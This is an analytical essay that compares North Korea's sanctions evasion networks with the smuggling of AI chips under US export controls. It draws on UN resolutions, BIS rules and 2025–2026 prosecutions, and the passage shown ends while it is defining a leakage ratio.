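# What North Korea's sanctions evasion shows about enforcing AI chip export controls

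## Two sets of controls and the argument that links them

North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) has been under United Nations (UN) sanctions since 2006, when it first tested a nuclear weapon. The sanctions aim to keep weapons technology out of the country and to cut off the income that pays for it. Since October 2022, the United States has also restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Smugglers try to get around both sets of controls. UN investigators, governments and researchers have followed the DPRK's evasion for close to two decades, while the record on AI chips covers only four years, which makes the older case an appealing but uncertain guide to how the newer one will develop.

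An export control is a law that forbids the sale of listed goods or technology to certain places, buyers or uses, or allows it only under licence. Sanctions are wider bans on trade, finance or work with a target. The sanctions on the DPRK include export controls, but they also cap some of its imports and forbid other countries to buy most of what it sells. The chip controls leave China free to earn money abroad and spend it on nearly everything else. Evasion usually happens through diversion, in which a seller lawfully ships goods to one buyer, who sends them on to another whom the controls exclude. Leakage is the quantity of goods that reaches the target in breach of the controls.

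### The sanctions on the DPRK

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the measures bind every member state. The Council banned the supply to North Korea of heavy conventional weapons, luxury goods, and everything on a set of international lists of nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology. Many items on those lists are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A precise machine tool, for example, can cut parts for a pump or for a uranium centrifuge. After a second test in 2009, the Council widened the arms embargo and created the Panel of Experts, which investigated breaches until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024.

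For the first ten years, most of the DPRK's ordinary trade stayed legal. That changed in 2016 and 2017, when the country carried out three more nuclear tests and flew its first intercontinental missiles. The Council responded with five main resolutions in under two years.

| Resolution | Adopted | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2270 | March 2016 | Inspection of all cargo to and from the DPRK; a ban on any item that a state judges could help the nuclear or missile programmes; a ban on coal and iron exports, except for sales meant to support ordinary people's livelihoods |
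| 2321 | November 2016 | A yearly cap on coal exports of 7.5 million tonnes or about $401 million, whichever comes first |
| 2371 | August 2017 | A complete ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood; a freeze on the number of DPRK workers abroad |
| 2375 | September 2017 | A ban on textile exports and joint ventures; a cap on refined oil imports of 2 million barrels a year |
| 2397 | December 2017 | A lower cap on refined oil of 500,000 barrels a year and a cap on crude oil of 4 million; a ban on selling the DPRK industrial machinery, vehicles and metals; the return of all its overseas workers by December 2019 |

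The Council began by denying the DPRK particular parts. When the livelihood exception for coal proved too loose, the Council replaced it with a numerical cap, and within nine months it replaced the cap with an outright ban. By the end of 2017 it was trying to deny the country the money and fuel to run a weapons programme at all. China and Russia vetoed a further tightening in May 2022, so the limits of December 2017 still apply. The United States and several of its allies also enforce their own sanctions.

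### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and factories in Taiwan make them.

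Chips differ greatly in power, so the number of chips a buyer has obtained is a poor measure of its computing power. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would supply the same computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, uses its own measure, total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200, its successor, has better memory but the same top speed, so it counts as one H100-equivalent by TPP.

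Converting chips to H100-equivalents by TPP can understate how useful they are for running finished models. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of just under 2,400 and so counts as about 0.15 of an H100. But how fast a chip runs a finished model depends heavily on how fast it can read its memory. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a study by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service, describes the H20 as a modified H100 optimised for running finished models. A thousand H20s are therefore a good deal more useful to a company running a public chatbot than their rating of 150 H100-equivalents suggests.

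### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Before 2022 the US government mostly restricted Chinese technology companies one at a time, by adding firms such as Huawei to a blacklist called the Entity List. On 7 October 2022 BIS switched to controlling the chips themselves. It required a licence to send China any chip above a set performance threshold, or any computer containing one, and it restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. Applications for China faced a "presumption of denial", which in practice came close to a ban. The controls can apply to chips made in Taiwan because BIS claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment.

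BIS explained its reasons again a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, partly through the AI models that such chips can train. BIS also defended the short notice it had given, arguing that with six months' warning, Chinese buyers could have acquired key chipmaking machines and stockpiled parts for supercomputers.

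The 2022 threshold depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon got below it by cutting that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, covered these chips too, because BIS now used total processing performance and performance relative to chip size. BIS also made two changes that matter for diversion. It extended the licence requirement to many other countries about which it had security concerns, and applied it to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell below the new thresholds.

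In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers, with China, Russia and the DPRK in the most restricted. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. By then it had restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, though a Congressional Research Service table dates the control to May. The administration reversed the H20 decision in July, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

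In December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip, in return for a 25% payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how the administration put this into law. The chips enter the United States from Taiwan for a security review, the government collects the 25% as an import tariff, and a BIS rule of 15 January 2026 makes an export licence possible. Under that rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS judges applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users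 in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users in China, Russia, the DPRK and several other countries. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, concludes that these changes have made US policy on advanced chips less clear.

The United States has licensed far more AI chips for China than have been delivered. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports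 that by mid-August Tencent and ByteDance had each received about 10,000 H200s. Any estimate of how much smuggling adds to China's computing power has to account for this lawful supply, and the result depends heavily on whether it counts approved or delivered chips.

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence", and so does the rule) formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and puts narrower controls in its place. With those in force, the position in December 2026 depends on where the buyer is and who owns it:

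- **Buyers in China.** Chips up to about the level of the H200 get case-by-case review. Anything more powerful, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, still faces a presumption of denial.
- **Chinese companies elsewhere.** They need a licence in every country outside the United States. Exporters had begun to doubt this after the Diffusion Rule lapsed, and in May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement of November 2023 had never stopped applying.
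- **Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.** Shipments to these five countries now need a licence, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the rule also restores the older licence requirements for the countries that BIS had covered in 2023.
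- **Data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.** Exporters need a licence for chips that they know will supply such customers with more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across linked sites. That is the output of about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the line have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the US export control system.

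### The argument from the DPRK's record

Five of the DPRK's six nuclear tests came after Resolution 1718, and so did its first successful flights of intercontinental missiles. The country did this with an income per head that South Korea's central bank puts at about a thirtieth of South Korea's. A sceptic about the chip controls can build on that as follows:

1. The DPRK, poor and under near-universal sanctions, still obtained the technology its weapons needed.
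2. AI chips are no harder to divert than the goods the DPRK obtained.
3. The chip controls are no better enforced than the DPRK sanctions.
4. Chinese buyers have at least as much money and motive as the DPRK's buyers.

Therefore the chip controls will leak at least as badly as the DPRK sanctions.

The claim about the DPRK is that controls leaked even though almost every government had promised to uphold them and the buyer had little cash. The other three claims are that the goods, the authorities and the buyer's budget are each at least as favourable to a smuggler in the Chinese case. If all of this is right, it would be surprising for chip controls to work better. But the argument needs all three comparisons. If chips were much harder to move unnoticed than machine tools or coal, China's greater wealth might only offset that difference, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

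A defender of the controls can accept every one of these premises and still deny that the controls will fail. The counter-argument has its own steps:

1. A weapons programme needs few foreign parts of any one kind, and it can gather them over years.
2. Frontier AI, meaning the development and large-scale use of the most capable models, needs very many chips, many of them working together.
3. A control on an input does its work if it holds the buyer below the quantity that the buyer needs.

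Therefore a leak that is enough for a weapons programme may not be enough for a frontier AI programme, even if the same share of the goods gets through.

Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the leading developers have since built far larger clusters. A few hundred smuggled items a year could transform a missile programme, but a few hundred H100s would be a small fraction of what Meta used for that model. A machine tool can also go on making centrifuge parts for decades, while an AI developer that wants to match its rivals has to keep buying newer chips.

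The strength of the counter-argument depends on the purpose of the controls, and BIS has named more than one. In its 2023 rule, BIS cited weapons design, military modernisation and surveillance. A military laboratory that wants to run an existing model may need only a modest number of chips, so a small leak may be enough and the DPRK comparison looks close. The November 2026 rule concentrates on training and running advanced models, where quantity matters much more. BIS set the threshold for a "significant" volume of rented computing power at the equivalent of about 760 H100s, which is far fewer than a frontier training run needs and well within the range that smugglers might hope to move.

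## How banned goods are diverted

The argument from the DPRK's record depends on AI chips being no harder to divert than the goods the DPRK obtained. To judge that, it helps to trace who orders the goods, what story the buyer tells the seller, which countries the goods pass through and who pays. UN reports and US court papers make this possible for the DPRK's suppliers and for the people accused of smuggling AI chips. These sources cover only networks that were caught, and most of the chip cases have not come to trial.

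### What counts as diversion

Diversion starts with a sale that looks lawful. The buyer can then divert the goods by reselling them or by using them itself in a way it had promised not to. In most documented cases the buyer lied from the start, and in some, prosecutors accuse the seller's own staff of helping. The controls therefore depend on someone checking the buyer's claims, either before the sale or later through an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as declared.

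The DPRK also obtains technology in ways that checks on buyers cannot stop, such as theft. *Shopping For Mass Destruction* (Salisbury, 2024), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how North Korean hackers broke into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile maker, in late 2021. They could read its email and copy its data until the company found them in May 2022.

A friendly state can also supply banned technology openly. Russia has bought North Korean missiles to fire at Ukraine, and the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024. Salisbury considers this relationship perhaps the most important influence on North Korea's future procurement. If Russia supplied weapons technology directly, or let North Korean agents buy goods freely there, North Korea would have much less need for deception.

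In a lawful workaround, the buyer obtains something the controls do not cover, as Chinese customers did with Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 chips. The DPRK has less room for workarounds because the UN bans anything that could help its weapons programmes, whatever the item's specifications. But Salisbury notes that goods just below the listed thresholds attract less scrutiny, and a UN member state reported in 2019 that North Korean agents were focusing partly on such goods.

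Each route calls for a different remedy. Regulators can close a workaround by redrafting the rule, as BIS did in 2023, but stricter checks on buyers would not stop hackers from breaking into a missile maker or a government from deliberately helping.

### The DPRK's procurement chain

Purchases start with North Korea's weapons organizations. Missile procurement falls mostly under the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees the Academy of National Defence Science. A UN member state told investigators that the academy has a procurement office that directs agents and front companies. Outsiders know less about nuclear procurement, but a trading company called Namchongang has bought equipment for the atomic energy ministry. Orders can be large. Salisbury cites at least four from early 2021, overseen by an agent named Kim Jong Dok, for more than 80 tonnes of a stainless steel used in missiles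 and 149 tonnes of other steels.

An agent abroad then takes over. Salisbury estimates that tens of these agents, or even more than a hundred, may be working at any one time, mostly in China and Russia. Many belong to state trading companies, and some hold diplomatic posts. In June 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned a couple in Beijing. It described the husband, Choe Chol Min, as a representative of the missile academy who received requests from North Korea and arranged for associates to fill them. His wife, a diplomat at the North Korean embassy, allegedly helped order bearings used in making ballistic missiles.

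Diplomats have done this work for decades. *From Missions to Missiles*, another RUSI paper, divides their role in sanctions evasion into raising money, buying goods and supporting others' work. Yun Ho-Jin, posted to the DPRK's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna from 1986, organised trade delegations, and some of the goods they bought ended up at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. When the DPRK left the agency in 1994, he used the same contacts to set up Namchongang in Beijing.

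To hide the real customer, the agent orders through a broker or a front company, a firm that looks independent but buys or sells for a hidden principal. The broker or front company declares a civilian use, which is often believable because many of the goods are ordinary industrial products. Carbon fibre for a centrifuge, for example, could also be used in a yacht or a golf club. Some sellers know who the customer is and do not mind, others avoid asking, and others are deceived. North Korean networks also reorganise often. One UN member state claimed that the DPRK restructures its import and export bodies every eight months, which would quickly make any published blacklist out of date.

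The goods then move through a hub, usually in China. A European exporter has little reason to worry about an order from China, where it may already have hundreds of normal customers. Most goods then go to North Korea by road, many over the bridge across the Yalu River at the border city of Dandong. Salisbury cites an earlier RUSI study of 150 Chinese companies that supplied between a fifth and a quarter of the world's exports to the DPRK in 2015 and 2016. Motor vehicles carried 93% of their shipments.

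Hong Kong and Macau played a similar part before China's own industry grew. In 1993 the Hong Kong authorities raided a company with North Korean links. According to British archives, the company was sending strategic goods to Macau, and couriers carried them from there to the DPRK. The next year it admitted exporting thousands of integrated circuits and components. The DPRK was therefore smuggling chips thirty years ago, although those chips were cheap and small enough to carry in a suitcase.

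Payments also go through third parties. Chinese trading companies have sold North Korean coal in China and used the proceeds to buy goods for North Korea. The supplier sees a payment from a Chinese firm, and the money need not pass through a North Korean bank. *Covert Carriers*, a briefing paper by the research group Small Arms Survey, drew on eleven Panel of Experts reports and found that global banks and logistics companies had unknowingly provided such services.

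Missile wreckage from Ukraine indicates that the supply chain still works. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, reported in February 2024 that it had found 290 imported electronic components in one North Korean missile. More than three-quarters were linked to companies in the United States. Most of the components that the group could date were made between 2021 and 2023, so they reached the missile within about three years, partly while the DPRK's borders were closed against Covid-19. Press reports have since suggested that some of the parts with European and Japanese markings were counterfeit, which weakens the evidence about where they came from but not about how recently the DPRK bought them.

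### Trucks, machine tools, coal and oil

In April 2012 the DPRK paraded an early design for an intercontinental missile on six eight-axle trucks. It had bought them from China the year before, saying they were for hauling timber. The diversion required no third country or long chain of brokers, only a false statement about how the trucks would be used. Heavy trucks have civilian uses, and once these had crossed the border no foreign inspector could see who was using them. According to a briefing that a UN member state gave the Panel in 2020, the DPRK was still struggling to build vehicles of that size itself, but by 2024 the Panel judged that it had become more self-sufficient in making them.

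The diversion of machine tools through Taiwan was more typical. Machine tools last so long that even a few were worth diverting. According to Salisbury, a Taiwanese court indicted a businessman for re-exporting three types of American machine tool to North Korea. US authorities arrested him and his son in 2013. They accused the son of setting up a US company that shipped his father hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of machine tools, so that the American manufacturers would see a domestic customer and the paperwork would show an export to Taiwan, a close US partner. The father later pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to two years in prison.

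Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a Chinese trading company run by Ma Xiaohong, claimed in a 2010 internal presentation to handle 20% of all trade between China and North Korea. The US Justice Department later published the presentation with an indictment. According to trade data, the company handled $532 million of that trade between 2011 and 2015. Most of it was ordinary commerce, but the shipments included aluminium ingots, aluminium oxide and a tungsten compound, all of which have military uses. US prosecutors accused Hongxiang of using a double set of ledgers and many front companies to give North Korean clients access to the American financial system, and they sought the forfeiture of $74 million. A second Dandong company, Zhicheng Metallic Material, imported nearly $700 million of North Korean coal between 2013 and 2017, according to a confidential source in a US complaint.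 RUSI's analysis of trade data put the total at nearly $500 million for 2014 to 2017.

In networks of this kind, sensitive goods are a small part of a large and mostly harmless trade. This makes them hard for customs officers to spot, but also means that stopping one company can disrupt a lot of trade at once. Salisbury adds that China's shipment-level data on exports to the DPRK have been unavailable since 2017, so the best evidence on how these networks operate is now almost ten years old.

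Smugglers more often transfer oil and coal at sea. A tanker loads fuel for an apparently ordinary customer, then meets a North Korean vessel in open water and pumps the cargo across, so neither ship needs to visit a port where officials might inspect it. The Security Council banned these ship-to-ship transfers in Resolution 2375. The Panel's March 2019 report described a transfer in October 2018, in which the tanker Yuk Tung passed about 57,600 barrels of fuel to a North Korean ship while using the identity of a vessel that was actually off West Africa. That delivery was more than a tenth of the DPRK's yearly allowance of refined oil.

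Smugglers take coal out of North Korea, so they hide where it came from. Indonesia detained the North Korean freighter Wise Honest in April 2018 with about 25,000 tonnes of coal aboard, and the United States seized the ship the following year.

### How large the network is

Individual cases like these don't show whether the DPRK relies on a few well-placed dealers or on many replaceable ones. C4ADS (2017), an American research group that studies illicit networks, argued that it relies on a few. The group called the DPRK's overseas system centralised, limited and vulnerable, and counted 5,233 Chinese companies that had traded with the country between 2013 and 2016, a small number to monitor for a trading partner as large as China.

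Mallory, Geneson and colleagues (2025), in *North Korea’s Black Knights and Dark Networks*, reached a less hopeful result. The team, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, mapped the evasion network from twelve years of Panel reports and other sources. Their typology has four kinds of participant: organisations, individuals, aircraft and ships. The individuals are of five types:

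- overseas workers
- overseas representatives of North Korean bodies
- diplomats
- intelligence operatives
- foreign facilitators, such as the Chinese owners of a front company

Together, the people and organisations involved in North Korea's sanctions evasion earn foreign currency, buy goods, move money and arrange transport. RAND found traces of their activity in nearly 140 countries, though China and Russia accounted for just over half of the activity the UN detected between 2010 and 2022.

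Mallory and colleagues then used network analysis to identify the participants whose removal would have disrupted the system most, and compared that list with the actual sanctions. Authorities had sanctioned fewer than a third of the best targets in procurement and transport, and close to two-fifths of those that raised revenue. The researchers estimate that sanctions might have needed to reach nearly 100 more entities to have the desired impact.

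The two studies are compatible if a modest number of dealers handle much of the trade but governments have left most of them alone. But RAND's calculation treats the network as fixed, and a network that regularly replaces its companies might have recovered even if governments had sanctioned every name on the list. The detected cases may also overstate or understate China's and Russia's share, depending on where the Panel's investigators found it easiest to work.

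### The prosecutions over AI chips

The largest chip case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers, the computers that hold AI chips in a data centre. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with diverting its servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

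Prosecutors allege in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and forwarded them to China. False records allegedly persuaded Supermicro's compliance staff that the buyer was the end user.

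The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's specific figure for diverted servers is at least $510 million, covering about three weeks in April and May 2025, though many news reports give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the goods diverted. How much of the remaining $2 billion reached China is a matter for trial.

The buyer also had to get through inspections. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled its warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, while the real machines were already in China. Supermicro's compliance team audited the site in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December 2025, when the US Commerce Department was about to inspect, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using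 a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the replicas and their boxes.

If the allegations are right, an auditor who counted boxes and read labels could have recorded servers as present when they were in another country. Switching the machines on would have made the deception much harder. Because of the cameras, this is one of the better documented parts of the case. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce Department's officer.

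Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice. Under his plea agreement, he must testify if prosecutors ask. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that servers were diverted and that somebody staged the inspections, but it does not prove that Liaw took part. A jury will probably have to decide that in 2027.

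Other prosecutions describe similar methods on a smaller scale.

| Case | What the smugglers allegedly did | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Houston, "Operation Gatekeeper" | Bought Nvidia chips inside the United States and relabelled them before export | A company and its owner pleaded guilty by December 2025; two other businessmen charged |
| Tampa | Bought chips through a property company | Four people charged in November 2025 |
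| California to Thailand | Sought millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment through Thailand | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Sent 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips to China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| EarthMade, Los Angeles | Shipped more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore | Owner arrested in October 2026 |

The Houston case matters because the main facts come from an admission. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the pleas and the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The Wire China, citing the plea agreement, reports that the owner, Hsu, initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo describes this as a standard domestic sale to a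 customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Houston prosecutors allege that a warehouse later replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN.

The front company in Tampa was Janford Realtor, which according to prosecutors had never completed a property deal. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. Police stopped two of the alleged shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100 chips and one of 50 H200 chips (Fortune, 2026). The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes the Thai route, in which the would-be buyers approached a hardware company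 in California.

The EarthMade case shows how little a smuggler had to conceal from customs. Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company near Los Angeles, allegedly sent servers to Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 and then on to China. According to prosecutors in Los Angeles, neither destination required a licence at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the shipments left. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia in ten months of 2024. The DPRK's networks also rely on payments from third parties, such as shipping companies, instead of the declared user of the goods. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that the ultimate customer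 was the Chinese government. Lui faces three charges, and no court has yet tested them.

By 1 December 2026, EconoTimes had counted 14 defendants in five US cases, with some guilty pleas and judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. The public record so far consists more of confessions and charges than of contested trials. The broad method is well established, because Sun and the Houston defendants admitted to versions of it. The quantities and the role of company insiders are much less certain.

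### Megaspeed and renting chips abroad

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is harder to classify. It grew out of a Chinese gaming business, and Tom's Hardware reports that it committed to buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware over a short period. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it imported 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator. US officials noticed that this was more than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold.

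Such a gap can have innocent explanations, since a company may buy chips well before it finishes the buildings to put them in. Nvidia's spokesperson said that it had found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China. Nvidia has an interest in that answer because it sold the chips, but it may also have had better access to the sites than outside critics. Singapore has confirmed that it is investigating, and US agencies are examining whether hardware went on to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were seeking records on a Singapore investigation in November 2026. The import figures are a reason to look for the missing chips, but they are not evidence that Megaspeed diverted them.

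Chinese companies may be using the chips even if every one is in its declared location. Megaspeed leases capacity to the Chinese technology group Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites. Engineers in China can connect over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, send it their data and code, and copy back the finished model without the chips entering China. Export controls traditionally follow goods across borders, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips that it could not lawfully import.

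Owning chips abroad was already more restricted, because the licence requirement of November 2023 follows Chinese companies and their subsidiaries into other countries. The legal position of a data centre like Megaspeed's has therefore depended heavily on who controls the company. If its owners are independent, it could buy the chips and rent them to Alibaba within the rules of the time, but if it was a front for a Chinese parent, its purchases would have needed licences even though the chips stayed in Malaysia. An inspector could have confirmed that every machine was in place without finding out who controlled the company.

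The November 2026 rule narrows the rental route by requiring a licence for chips that will serve Chinese customers above a set volume. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies based on the customer's ultimate parent, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also covers transfers within each country, such as a sale from a warehouse in Malaysia to another Malaysian firm. According to the Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the restrictions will probably hurt Chinese companies that train models in overseas data centres.

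Closing the rental route may or may not strengthen the chip controls. The owner of a rented chip, or the government of the country where it is located, can cut off the customer, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip. Lawful renting also gave Chinese developers a reason not to smuggle, and some of that demand may now shift to diversion. But unlimited renting would have let a Chinese company train a frontier model on the chips that the controls were meant to deny it. The new rule is meant to allow small-scale access while stopping training runs. It relies on data-centre companies to know who their customers really are, so Chinese developers could now use front companies to rent chips as well as to buy them.

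The DPRK sanctions were also extended beyond goods. The DPRK had 1,086 postgraduate students in China in 2015, and some worked on subjects with military uses. One, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, studied shock damping, which has applications in missile launchers. The DPRK could gain from such work without any banned item crossing the border. In 2016 the Security Council banned specialised teaching and most scientific cooperation that could help the weapons programmes. At least a dozen North Korean students left Harbin the next summer, while others switched to permitted subjects such as management. Universities could carry out the rule because they knew which students were North Korean, whereas a data centre operator may have only a customer's company name and bank account.

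### Where the two chains match and where they differ

Suppliers to Chinese AI companies and agents buying for North Korea's missile programme obtain banned goods in much the same way. They find or create a buyer that the seller will accept, in a place that raises no alarm. North Korea's agents often used Taiwan, Hong Kong or mainland China, while the alleged chip smugglers used Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. They then need documents that name a false end user, plain packaging or a vague description of the goods, and a payer who can't be traced to the real customer. Most of the methods alleged in the EarthMade indictment also appear in the Taiwanese machine-tool case.

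The first large difference is in the purchase. A North Korean agent can buy steel, bearings or pumps from thousands of manufacturers, and Salisbury believes that Chinese industry alone could now supply most, perhaps all, of the dual-use goods the DPRK needs. An advanced AI chip comes from Nvidia or one of a few rivals, usually inside a server from a handful of manufacturers. The smuggler has to buy openly, in bulk, from a company that records each sale. Supermicro's alleged pass-through buyer diverted at least $510 million of servers in about three weeks, almost as much as all the trade attributed to Hongxiang in five years. A purchase of that size should be much easier to notice than a few tonnes of aluminium powder.

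But charges came only in 2026, over purchases that began in 2024. One reason for the delay may be that sellers gain from the sale. The honest exporters whom the DPRK's agents deceived usually had little to lose by refusing one odd order for machine tools, whereas a server maker that turns away a $2.5 billion customer loses a large part of its growth. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors also allege that senior people at the company helped deceive its own compliance staff, which Liaw denies. If a jury convicts him, market concentration will look like a weaker safeguard, because a control that relies on a few companies also depends on the honesty of the people who run their sales.

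Chip smuggling also involves different people from North Korean procurement. Of the five types in RAND's typology, only the foreign facilitator plays a clear part in the chip cases. The defendants are brokers, small business owners and a company executive, and none of the charges against them depends on the involvement of Chinese diplomats or intelligence officers. In North Korea's case, a state agency plans the purchases, protects its agents with diplomatic passports and replaces them when they fall under suspicion. The alleged chip smugglers are private citizens whom the United States can arrest if they live or travel there, and several did live there. Prosecution is therefore a greater threat to them than to a North Korean trade representative in Dandong, though other profit-seeking dealers may quickly replace those who are arrested.

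The two chains differ most at their destinations. The DPRK's suppliers in China were breaking UN resolutions that bind China, however loosely it enforced them, and the goods then had to enter a small, isolated country through a few crossings. A smuggled AI server ends up in China, whose government does not accept the American controls. Breaking an American export rule is not an offence under Chinese law, so a dealer there can resell the server openly, and the buyer can install, repair and use it without hiding it from the local authorities. The countries that servers pass through are not bound by the American rules either. When Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, it charged them with fraud, for allegedly misleading the suppliers about where the servers would end up.

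Almost all the opportunities to stop a chip diversion come early, at the manufacturer, at the American border or in the transit country. The DPRK sanctions also allowed for interception later, all the way to the Yalu River, and for pressure on China, which had voted for them. The early checks on chips could be stronger than any available against North Korean steel orders, because chips have few sellers and the shipments are valuable. Until November 2026, though, exporters could send servers to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, and the main safeguard was the buyer's own statement of how it would use them.

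## What leakage means and how it is measured

Court cases and UN investigations show how smugglers move banned goods, but not how much arrives in total or whether that amount defeats the purpose of the controls. To answer those questions, an analyst needs to know how much got through undetected and how much the target would have bought without the controls, and no government has either number.

### Quantity, cost, delay and denial

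An export control can reduce the quantity of goods its target obtains, raise the price the target pays, delay delivery, or deny the target the capability it wanted the goods for. A government may achieve some of these effects without the others. If smugglers deliver every chip a laboratory ordered, but at twice the normal price and six months late, the control has raised the price and delayed the chips without reducing their quantity. A control may also cut a country's supply by nine-tenths without denying it a weapon, if the remaining tenth is enough to build one.

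The leakage ratio measures quantity alone. It is the leakage divided by what the target would have obtained without the controls:

leakage ratio = quantity smuggled ÷ quantity the target would have obtained without controls

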